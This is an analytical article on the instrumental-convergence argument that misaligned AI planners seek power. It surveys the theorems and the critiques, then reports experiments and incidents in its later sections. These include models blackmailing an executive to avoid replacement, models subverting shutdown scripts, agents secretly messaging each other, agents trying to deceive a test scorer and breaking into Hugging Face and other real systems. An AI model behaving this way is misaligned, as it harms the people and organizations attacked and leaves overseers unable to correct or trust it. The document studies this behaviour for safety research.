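Designers may also have no intentions about how the system should respond to some inputs, such as an asteroid hitting near the grid. Carlsmith suggests asking in such cases whether they *would* want the behavior. He doesn't use "unwanted" in every case because it covers too much. For example, someone might want AlphaStar to play better, but its failure to do so isn't misaligned.

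Deciding whether behavior comes from a system's objectives can be just as difficult. Christiano's apple buyer is trying to do what its operator wants, but it wrongly believes the operator prefers apples. Another engineer might conclude from the same purchase that the system's objective is to buy apples. They could test this by telling the system that the operator prefers oranges and watching whether it switches. Similarly, the grid system might be neglecting town B because it believes the power lines there are down. If it learns that the lines are intact and still sends no electricity, false belief is a poor explanation. This test, too, could mislead the engineers if the system recognized it.

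Carlsmith has no rigorous account of which behavior comes from a system's objectives, and he doubts that the distinction is always deep. If necessary, he says, we could talk only about unintended behavior, or only about catastrophic behavior, instead of alignment.

Some behavior also fits the definition of misaligned power-seeking without being very alarming. Carlsmith gives the example of a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys human instructions. The incident arguably counts if the robot's objective leads it to restrain anyone who runs, but not if it mistook one person for another, because the cause was then a false belief. In another of his examples, an AI system that hacks very well but writes poorly is less threatening if it seeks power through journalism than through hacking.

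He decides not to narrow the definition to exclude such cases, so a single wrongful restraint could be enough to make the police robot practically PS-misaligned, even though any passing officer could order it to let go.

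## The argument from planning to power-seeking

The electrical grid system could neglect town B without ever seeking power, but Carlsmith expects such cases to be exceptions. His version of the instrumental convergence hypothesis is that if an APS system isn't fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behavior involves strategically aware planning for problematic objectives, then "in general and by default" we should expect that it isn't fully PS-aligned either.

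A single physics-compatible input is enough to make a system fall short of full PS-alignment, even if the system never receives that input. We therefore can't infer from the hypothesis alone how often such a system would seek power in use.

### How the inference works

Carlsmith's basic argument is that power helps agents achieve their objectives, almost by definition. He uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that serves its objectives, whatever they are. Following Bostrom and the researcher Stephen Omohundro, Carlsmith lists things that increase an agent's power: continuing to exist, keeping its objectives unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources.

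For any particular circumstance, the inference has three assumptions and a conclusion:

1. The system would be planning for problematic objectives in that circumstance.
2. Seeking power there would promote those objectives.
3. The models it plans with are good enough for it to recognize this.
4. So, by default, we should expect it to seek power there.

Suppose the grid system is trying to keep the power on in town A during a storm, and a neighboring utility has idle computers that would improve its forecasts. The system is an agentic planner, so it chooses actions for their effect on town A, and because it also has strategic awareness, its models include the computers and what it could do with them.

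The second assumption depends on the objective and the circumstances, so none of the three APS properties guarantees it, but advanced capability makes it true more often. A system that was a poor hacker would probably fail to break into the utility and might get shut down, which wouldn't help town A. A superb hacker could take the computers at little risk. The APS properties also don't make an objective problematic. A system with good objectives would find power useful too, but its objectives can rule out ways of getting power that its designers don't want.

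Carlsmith gives a rudimentary example of resource-seeking from OpenAI. Its researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment, with blocks and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. The hiders had no obvious direct use for the ramp, but the seekers could use it against them.

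The agents fought over resources although nobody had rewarded them for having any. This is still weak evidence for the whole inference from planning to power-seeking, because it isn't clear how much the agents planned, and because the researchers weren't trying to discourage the behavior. Carlsmith's impression is that they designed the experiment to see whether tool use would emerge.

People are strategically aware planners too, and most of them don't seem especially power-seeking. Carlsmith accepts that power-seeking depends on an agent's objectives, abilities and circumstances as well as on planning. Most people have roughly the same abilities as their peers, face laws and social pressure, and have ethical objections to many ways of gaining power. For most of them, devoting their lives to starting a billion-dollar company makes little sense because the returns are too low, but most would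 walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. The check satisfies the inference's second assumption because it makes power easy to gain. A system with advanced capability might come across many more such opportunities than a person does.

Other critics attribute human ambition to evolution, which often selected for it directly. Carlsmith replies that power is useful to agents with any history, so his argument doesn't depend on AI systems resembling people. He takes more seriously the stronger objection that developers can try to train power-seeking out of their systems, whereas nobody tried to remove it from humans as they evolved.

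### Where the inference can fail

Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, so there could be exceptions, such as a system that never considers seeking power. A version of the grid system might plan carefully to supply only town A but never consider plans that involve taking over other computers. Training might produce such a system, since developers will penalize any power-seeking they see, and this might also discourage the system from thinking about it. The conclusion could then be false even if all three assumptions were true.

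Carlsmith hopes that such systems are easy to train but doubts it, because they would have to plan with an accurate model of the world while consistently ignoring some of the most useful facts in it. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report, drew a comparison with people, who rarely consider plans that involve murder, perhaps because their upbringing discouraged it. Carlsmith replies that murder rarely serves people's objectives anyway, because they think it wrong and have many other reasons to avoid it. He expects that people who would regularly benefit from murder, such as sociopaths in very violent and lawless places, would consider it much more often.

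A system could also have problematic objectives that power-seeking wouldn't serve, which would make the second assumption false. For example, the grid system might favor town A but rank any plan involving unauthorized power very low. Carlsmith thinks building such a system is probably about as hard as giving it good objectives in general. He also finds the line between these two exceptions blurry, since we could describe a system that always ignores a type of plan as having an objective against it.

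He warns that weak forms of planning and strategic awareness may not support the inference, and says he tried to build its validity into his definitions. This protects the hypothesis from some counterexamples. If "agentic planning" means the kind of planning that supports predictions about power, then a system that ignores an obvious route to power may not count as an agentic planner in that circumstance. But the hypothesis then covers only systems that plan in this demanding sense, and how many real systems do so is an empirical question.

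Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that avoids the concept of planning. Suppose a system reliably brings about some type of outcome in many complex circumstances, and we have reason to expect it to do so in a new one. If seeking power there would help bring about that outcome, we should expect the system to seek it. But he concedes that this argument is weaker if developers trained the system to achieve its results without any power-seeking they could observe.

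### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to make the usefulness of power mathematically precise. A small example illustrates their central idea. An agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a room that it can never leave. The second leads to a hallway with three more rooms, and the agent must enter one of these and stay there. Once the agent is in a room, it gets some reward from that room at every step.

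Suppose someone draws the four rooms' rewards independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so the best room is behind the second door three times in four. An agent that knows the rewards and cares enough about the future will usually take the second door. But an agent that cares only about the next step's reward will compare the hallway with the first room. If the hallway's reward is drawn the same way, the agent will choose each door half the time.

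Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by the average reward an agent could obtain if it acted optimally:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state, and *R*(*s*) is the reward there. *V*\* is the total reward from acting optimally. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1 and higher for more patient agents. E is an average over possible rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent in the first room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. In the hallway its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

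We can say that "most" rewards favor the second door without assuming a particular distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and the highest is in the first room in only six of them. For every assignment that favors the first door, we can make three that favor the second by swapping the first room's reward with another room's. Turner and colleagues use this kind of counting in their proofs. If the possibilities that follow action A include a relabeled copy of those that follow action B, then A is optimal under at least as many assignments as B.

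The version of the result that covers all discount rates requires symmetries that few environments have. Another version applies more widely but assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so that only the states where it finally settles matter. Such agents tend not to settle in any one given state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which would leave them stuck in a single state. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it best to stay alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

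The theorems cover environments with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent sees everything relevant and always acts optimally. The theorems also give every assignment of rewards equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random. They expect their main conclusions to extend beyond these conditions, and they conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they prove neither claim.

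The theorems mainly support the inference's second assumption, that power would help the system achieve its objectives. They show that power would be useful for most objectives if we count them in this way. But they don't show that real systems plan, or that their models represent power well enough for the systems to recognize its uses.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner himself came to doubt that optimal agents were a good guide to real ones. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he said that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural or improper way to frame the properties people want from a transformative AI agent. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls studying optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. By 2024, his doubts had grown, and he titled an essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

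An optimal policy by definition earns the most reward possible, but training may produce an agent that doesn't pursue reward at all. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a broader condition, retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing which outcomes it targets can change what it does. They show that this condition is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies, and that many procedures meet it, including some that learn from their environment. Turner thinks this paper, unlike the first, could apply to realistic agents.

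For example, suppose an agent in front of the two doors learns the rewards of only two rooms, chosen at random, and heads for the better one. It will often miss the best room, but averaged over all 24 assignments, it still takes the second door three times in four, because its method treats all the rooms alike. An agent that flips a coin to choose a door is not retargetable, because it takes the second door half the time whatever the rewards are.

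However, the broader result is less closely connected to Carlsmith's inference. The agent that learned about two rooms took the second door to reach a particular room, not to keep its options open, and more of the rooms happened to be on that side. A system with no concept of power can show this kind of tendency.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers how training narrows an agent's possible goals. The paper defines "training-compatible" goals as the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behavior was compatible with either wanting the coin or wanting to reach the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the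 end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or continue. If it continues, it can reach only states it never visited in training, so its training places no limits on their rewards. If a training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training equally well but makes the agent avoid shutdown. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that don't, so the agent will avoid shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. With three such states, this is three quarters, the same proportion as with the two doors.

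The proof counts the reward for shutdown only once, while an agent can collect another state's reward repeatedly by returning to it. Later rewards count for less, however, so the number of suitable states depends on how much each step of delay reduces a reward's value. If the reduction is 10 percent, a state where the agent can stay forever is suitable if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. If the reduction is 1 percent, the limit is 459 steps.

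Krakovna and Kramar's most important simplifying assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the training. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return to any familiar state. Under these assumptions, good behavior in training gives little reassurance about how the agent will choose between shutting down and continuing in an unfamiliar situation.

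### Does counting objectives tell us anything about real ones?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the random choice of goals, developing a critique from his earlier paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Suppose the first door in the two-door example leads to nine dream states instead of one room. If we assign rewards at random to all 12 final outcomes, the best will be behind the first door three times in four. By the same counting that predicts agents will avoid shutdown, most agents would choose to stay in Dreamland forever.

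Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They could accept the prediction, but then engineers could easily remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. He is sympathetic to the second reply, but points out that making it means abandoning the counting behind the prediction about shutdown.

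The second reply seems right, but part of the original conclusion may still hold. Many objectives depend on what happens in the outside world, while few depend on which sheep a system is counting. A running system can affect the outside world in many more ways than one that has shut down. But this argument is about which objectives AI systems are likely to have, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

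Thorstad makes a related objection to swapping rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers describes someone who likes robbing old ladies, but it doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of assigning values to them will favor a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. Similarly, he says, an AI system that can learn about values, and whose training is imperfect but reasonably good, would not need luck to prefer shutdown to harming people.

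This objection also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption about how training determines goals. Their CoinRun example gives some support to both sides. The agent learned an unintended goal that fit its training perfectly, but that goal was an obvious alternative to the intended one, far from a random choice among all the compatible goals. To predict whether an APS system will seek power, we need to know which alternatives training tends to produce, and we can't learn this by counting all the possible ones.

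Even if agents' desires are random, this may give less support to instrumental convergence than its defenders expect. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) uses decision theory to work out what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds that they would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping their desires unchanged. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents may tend to keep their options open.

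Such a bias can be very small. Suppose an agent has three options, two with certain outcomes and one that is a coin flip between two other outcomes, and it values each of the four outcomes at a random number from 0 to 1. With no bias, it would choose the coin flip one time in three. The coin flip has the highest expected value 7 times in 24, or about 29 percent of the time. This bias against leaving things to chance is real, but it would be of little use for predicting what any one agent will do.

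According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with. This is an objection to the second assumption, since it implies that taking power from people might not help the agent. The objection is strongest for agents whose plans depend on human cooperation, and weaker for an agent that could do people's work itself.

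*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges another item on Carlsmith's list, keeping one's objectives unchanged. It argues that an agent doesn't act irrationally by giving up a goal, because once the goal has changed, the old one gives the agent no reason to do anything. This may be right about what rationality requires, but Carlsmith's planner ranks future outcomes by its current objectives. If a system wants to supply town A and can see that retraining would make it stop, it will usually rank being retrained low, whether or not giving up its objective would be irrational.

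*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but also limits on how well the claim predicts behavior. In many situations, none of an agent's options gives it more power than the others in a sense that would matter for a wide range of goals. For example, if one option gives a system money and another gives it access to a laboratory, which is better depends on what the system is trying to do. The claim predicts behavior better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since this would help with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence may therefore be more informative about rare, potentially catastrophic choices than about everyday ones.

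### Wanting power and wanting enough of it

Carlsmith's second assumption requires power-seeking to "promote" a system's objectives. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments of this kind need an account of what promoting a goal is, and finds that neither of two existing kinds of account supports the dangerous conclusion. One kind explains promotion in terms of probability. On a simple version, stealing a server promotes a system's goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. But the system might be even more likely to succeed if it asked its owner for a server.

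We should compare a plan with the other plans the planner could carry out. We should therefore read the second assumption as requiring that some plan involving unintended power-seeking rank above the available plans that don't. This condition is harder to meet, but it fits Carlsmith's own example. Starting a company might help most people achieve some of their aims, but they have better ways to spend their time.

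Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires much more than the usefulness of power. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

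Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. His example complements Carlsmith's, in which people are willing to pick up a check. That willingness shows that people want power when it is easy and harmless to get, but not that they would harm other people to get it.

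Carlsmith can reply that his second assumption covers everything a system cares about. If a system cares enough about honesty, stealing doesn't serve its objectives overall, so the inference doesn't imply that it will steal. Thorstad's example therefore doesn't refute the inference, but it shows that the second assumption can be false even when power would be very useful. For the assumption to be true, a system's objectives would have to be wrong in a particular way. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but would hardly disempower humanity over it. To do that, he says, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

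He doubts that training will produce such extreme errors in systems that understand morality. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is evidence against the fear that an advanced system would take instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could gain real power, since a system can know what people want without wanting it too.

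Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that an AI system might want some power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare such systems to nation-states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about people in other states.

These objections mostly concern later steps in Carlsmith's argument. His hypothesis about instrumental convergence predicts only that a misaligned planner will show *some* misaligned power-seeking on *some* input, so resisting a shutdown would be enough. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues argue for shutdown avoidance when they needed to argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But Carlsmith lists shutdown avoidance as a power-seeking behavior, so the result is relevant to his argument.

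Carlsmith's premise on disempowerment concerns the combined effect of many systems, so he also doesn't need any one of them to want control of the world. A thousand systems that each took over one company's computers might leave people with little control, even if none wanted more than that. Thorstad is right that neither the theorems nor the general usefulness of power establishes such an outcome. Carlsmith has to argue separately that limited power-seeking would add up to disempowerment and that people would fail to correct it.

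### Can developers train power-seeking away?

In his review, Garfinkel was skeptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it and wary of relying on the notion of objectives, as the first assumption does. He also wanted Carlsmith to be clearer about the role of planning and about what difference it would make if a system consisted of many separate parts.

Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, which Garfinkel suggested, shows how the inference from planning to power-seeking can apply to a system made of several programs, even if none of them has power as a goal. If one program searches for plans that another predicts will raise earnings, the first may propose spying on a rival company. However, people can read the plans that pass between the programs and block the bad ones, which they might not be able to do with a single neural network.

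Garfinkel also thought that developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Training might produce such systems by giving them objectives that power-seeking wouldn't serve, which would make the second assumption false, or by stopping them from considering power-seeking plans, in which case the conclusion wouldn't follow. Garfinkel assigned a probability of 15 percent to the premise that alignment is hard, compared with Carlsmith's 40 percent.

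Ngo and colleagues expect training to have nearly the opposite effect. In their account, a system with misaligned goals behaves well as long as it predicts that its supervisors would penalize anything else. Its good behavior earns high rewards, which reinforce the misaligned goals that led to it. Once the system detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly.

Penalizing power-seeking could produce a system that doesn't seek power or one that only delays seeking it until a better opportunity arises. Both would behave the same way in training, so researchers could tell them apart only by observing what they do when they could gain power and don't expect to be penalized for it.

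## What experiments and incidents show about power-seeking

Researchers can study power-seeking by building a situation in which a model has a chance to gain or keep power, or by examining incidents in which something went wrong and gave a model that chance. A case counts as misaligned power-seeking only if the designers didn't intend the behavior, the system was actively trying to gain or keep power, and the cause was a problem with its objectives, not just a false belief or a lack of skill.

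The requirement about objectives is hard to apply to language models, because much of what a model is trying to do comes from its prompt. Suppose a user tells an agent to finish a report whatever it takes, and the agent locks the user's colleagues out of a shared folder so nobody can change the figures. The careless instruction contributed, but a prompt is an input, and designers want a model to pursue a user's goal by acceptable means, so the agent has still shown a problem with its objectives on that input. If the prompt had misled the agent into thinking the folder was its own, the cause would instead have been a false belief.

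Early studies asked language models whether they would want more power, often using questionnaires that other models had written. They also used the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which scored agents for power-seeking in text-based games. Since Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, researchers have been able to observe how models act.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It could send messages without anyone's approval. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

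Anthropic varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions. Either factor alone led some models to blackmail, which they almost never did when neither was present. Other scenarios gave models a chance to leak company secrets or, in extreme cases, to take actions that could lead to someone's death. According to Anthropic's post, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider showed at least some willingness to do such things. Anthropic attributes this behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion.

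Blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced is an active effort to keep power, and no developer intended it. The models' written reasoning often mentioned both the threat of replacement and the leverage, so misreading the emails doesn't explain the blackmail. It is harder to know whether the models took the scenario seriously. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This is some evidence that it wasn't just role-playing for its testers, though what a model writes about being tested may not match what it has recognized.

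Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious remaining way to avoid replacement, and it knew of no such case in real use. But the fictional emails were a physics-compatible input, so the result suggests that these models were not fully PS-aligned, as instrumental convergence would predict. It is much weaker evidence about practical PS-alignment, because few office assistants will face replacement within hours while knowing that the person replacing them is having an affair.

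### Working past a shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, ran a simpler test. Its earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, notes that researchers have predicted for decades that smarter AI systems would learn to prevent their own shutdown to finish their tasks. In the experiments, a model answered a series of easy questions. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next question would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions.

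*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al.) reports the full results, which cover more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. Under some conditions, a model did so in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rates differed greatly between models and depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their own rules. This surprised the researchers because developers generally train models to give those rules priority.

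Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation for the shutdown resistance. The company's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's setup and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that complying with a shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting.

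This check is like telling a system that its operator prefers oranges and seeing whether it stops buying apples. Gemini changed its behavior once it had the right information, which suggests that it had held a false belief about what the user wanted. If so, its resistance in this setup would be unintended but not misaligned on Carlsmith's definition. This explanation is less convincing for trials in which a prompt had already told the model plainly not to interfere. A model could still misread such a prompt, because it doesn't specify which instruction takes priority if the two conflict. But an employee would rarely be confused about whether to finish a quiz or obey a rule against disabling the off switch.

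One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that ambiguity was the wrong explanation even for Gemini. The commenter said a model might recognize that avoiding a shutdown is useful for many goals, but not treat this as a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. Another commenter thought the results gave little evidence of a general form of instrumental convergence, in which training has made a model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. They distinguished this from a narrow form, in which a model avoids a shutdown because it would interrupt the task at hand.

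Carlsmith argues that power is useful as a means, so his inference doesn't require models to value survival for its own sake. A model that disables an off switch only to finish a quiz is behaving as he would predict. The results do suggest that the tendency is weak when the objective is trivial, since one clear sentence was enough to outweigh it. A more informative experiment would train a lasting goal into a model and then test whether the same sentence still worked.

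*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people might base on this evidence:

- Some leading systems today resist shutdown in some situations.
- Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will likely do so too.
- Without such intervention, some leading future systems will likely resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe.

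Palisade's experiments bear most directly on the first, and the argument for catastrophe needs the third. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could equally be evidence *against* widespread resistance. It also questions whether resistance is always undesirable. For example, a hospital would want the system that runs its ventilators to refuse a hacker's shutdown command. Carlsmith's definition allows for this case, because he assumes only that designers want a system to accept a shutdown through the proper channels. The quiz experiments involved no such complication, but a model in them could have gained nothing of value by staying on.

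### Power-seeking during routine work

Models in both sets of experiments faced an immediate threat of replacement or shutdown. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) looked for power-seeking when nothing provoked it. Models acted as administrators of a realistic simulated Linux system and were given ordinary maintenance work. The benchmark covers five kinds of behavior: self-preservation, increasing one's own autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealing one's actions. Behavior counted only if it went beyond what the task required.

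Another language model judged the transcripts, and Azarm and Wei used human ratings to correct for its errors. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5 percent, depending on the model. To check the method, they also ran trials in which the prompt explicitly told a model to seek power, and they detected power-seeking every time. So the method catches blatant power-seeking, but an agent might seek power more subtly when nobody has told it to.

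Azarm and Wei describe these rates as minimal, which is fair for a study of what models tend to do. Practical PS-alignment is a stricter standard. If an administrator seeks power in 5 percent of independent jobs, it has less than a 1 percent chance of completing 100 jobs without doing so. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model's true rate is zero or merely low, and it is hard to distinguish the two from a limited number of runs.

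Azarm and Wei found more pronounced problems of other kinds, including specification gaming (satisfying the literal terms of a task in an unintended way) and resistance to changes in a model's goal. They report that resistance separately from power-seeking, but Carlsmith would count it as power-seeking, since his list of examples includes resisting retraining and Bostrom's includes preserving one's goals. By Carlsmith's definition, the rate of power-seeking in this study could therefore be higher than the headline figures.

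Specification gaming is not power-seeking by itself, since a model that passes a test by copying the answer gains nothing it could use elsewhere. But in July 2026, attempts to game a test led OpenAI's agents to take control of other people's computers.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The test requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

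Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

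Many agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag without breaking into anything, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to look for information about it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

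METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
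| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 percent of these agents, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its source code. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely. Its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was analyzing, so the findings may be too charitable.

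The attack was clearly unintended, since ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the specified flaw. The transcripts contradict the claim in Fortune (2026), published in July before METR's investigation, that the models didn't know they were hacking, though not its claim that they were just completing a task. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and one noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, on the grounds that this would be social engineering. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did.

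The agents also sought power as a means to an end. They gained credentials and control of servers in case they proved useful, though neither raises a score by itself. According to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials that might help the whole group.

The agents showed much less interest in self-preservation. Several deliberately ruined their own chances, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn from the result. Carlsmith observes in a footnote that an agent can also have reason to promote the survival and resources of *other* agents with similar objectives, such as copies of itself. That describes most of the agents here, so their behavior may not be the exception to Bostrom's list that it appears to be. There are also simpler explanations. Some of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves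 and had little to lose, and a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

The hardest question is whether the agents' objectives or their beliefs were at fault. If they had known that nobody would check how they got the flag, they would probably have submitted it, and most of them would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Their false belief was therefore part of the cause, but it can't be the whole cause, because an agent that wanted to complete the task as instructed would not have tried to deceive a strict scorer. With correct beliefs, the agents would still have cheated, but they would have needed less power to do it.

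OpenAI traces the problem to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced the probing. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased. Both behaviors fit Carlsmith's expectation that a system may learn to pursue a substitute for what its designers want, in this case a passing score. CyberScoop reported in August that OpenAI had concluded the failure was one of alignment as much as security.

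People were slow to stop the agents. An OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realize the significance of this behavior. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and within days the agents had set up a new message board. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster before OpenAI detected them on July 19.

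But METR found little evidence that the agents were trying to resist people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about avoiding detection by humans. When the agents' access to Hugging Face stopped working, one told the others that the credential no longer worked, and another assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. No agent tried to alert a human, and METR's search of the transcripts found only a handful that considered it.

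### Breaches in other companies' tests

*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and that it found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed the real systems of outside organizations during hacking tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the models had a fictional scenario and a flag to find, and Anthropic believed it had sealed off the test environment. But a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic says it had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public models, but that the models had their normal safety training.

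These cases are harder to classify than the intrusion into Hugging Face. A model that believes every computer it can reach is part of an exercise may break into a real company while trying to do what its testers want. The break-in is unintended and gains the model some power, but it results from a false belief for which the testers were largely responsible. Once the model has good evidence that the company is real, that belief no longer excuses the break-in. According to Paganini, the three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype) each responded differently to such evidence. The same misconfiguration could therefore lead to an honest mistake by one model and misaligned power-seeking by another.

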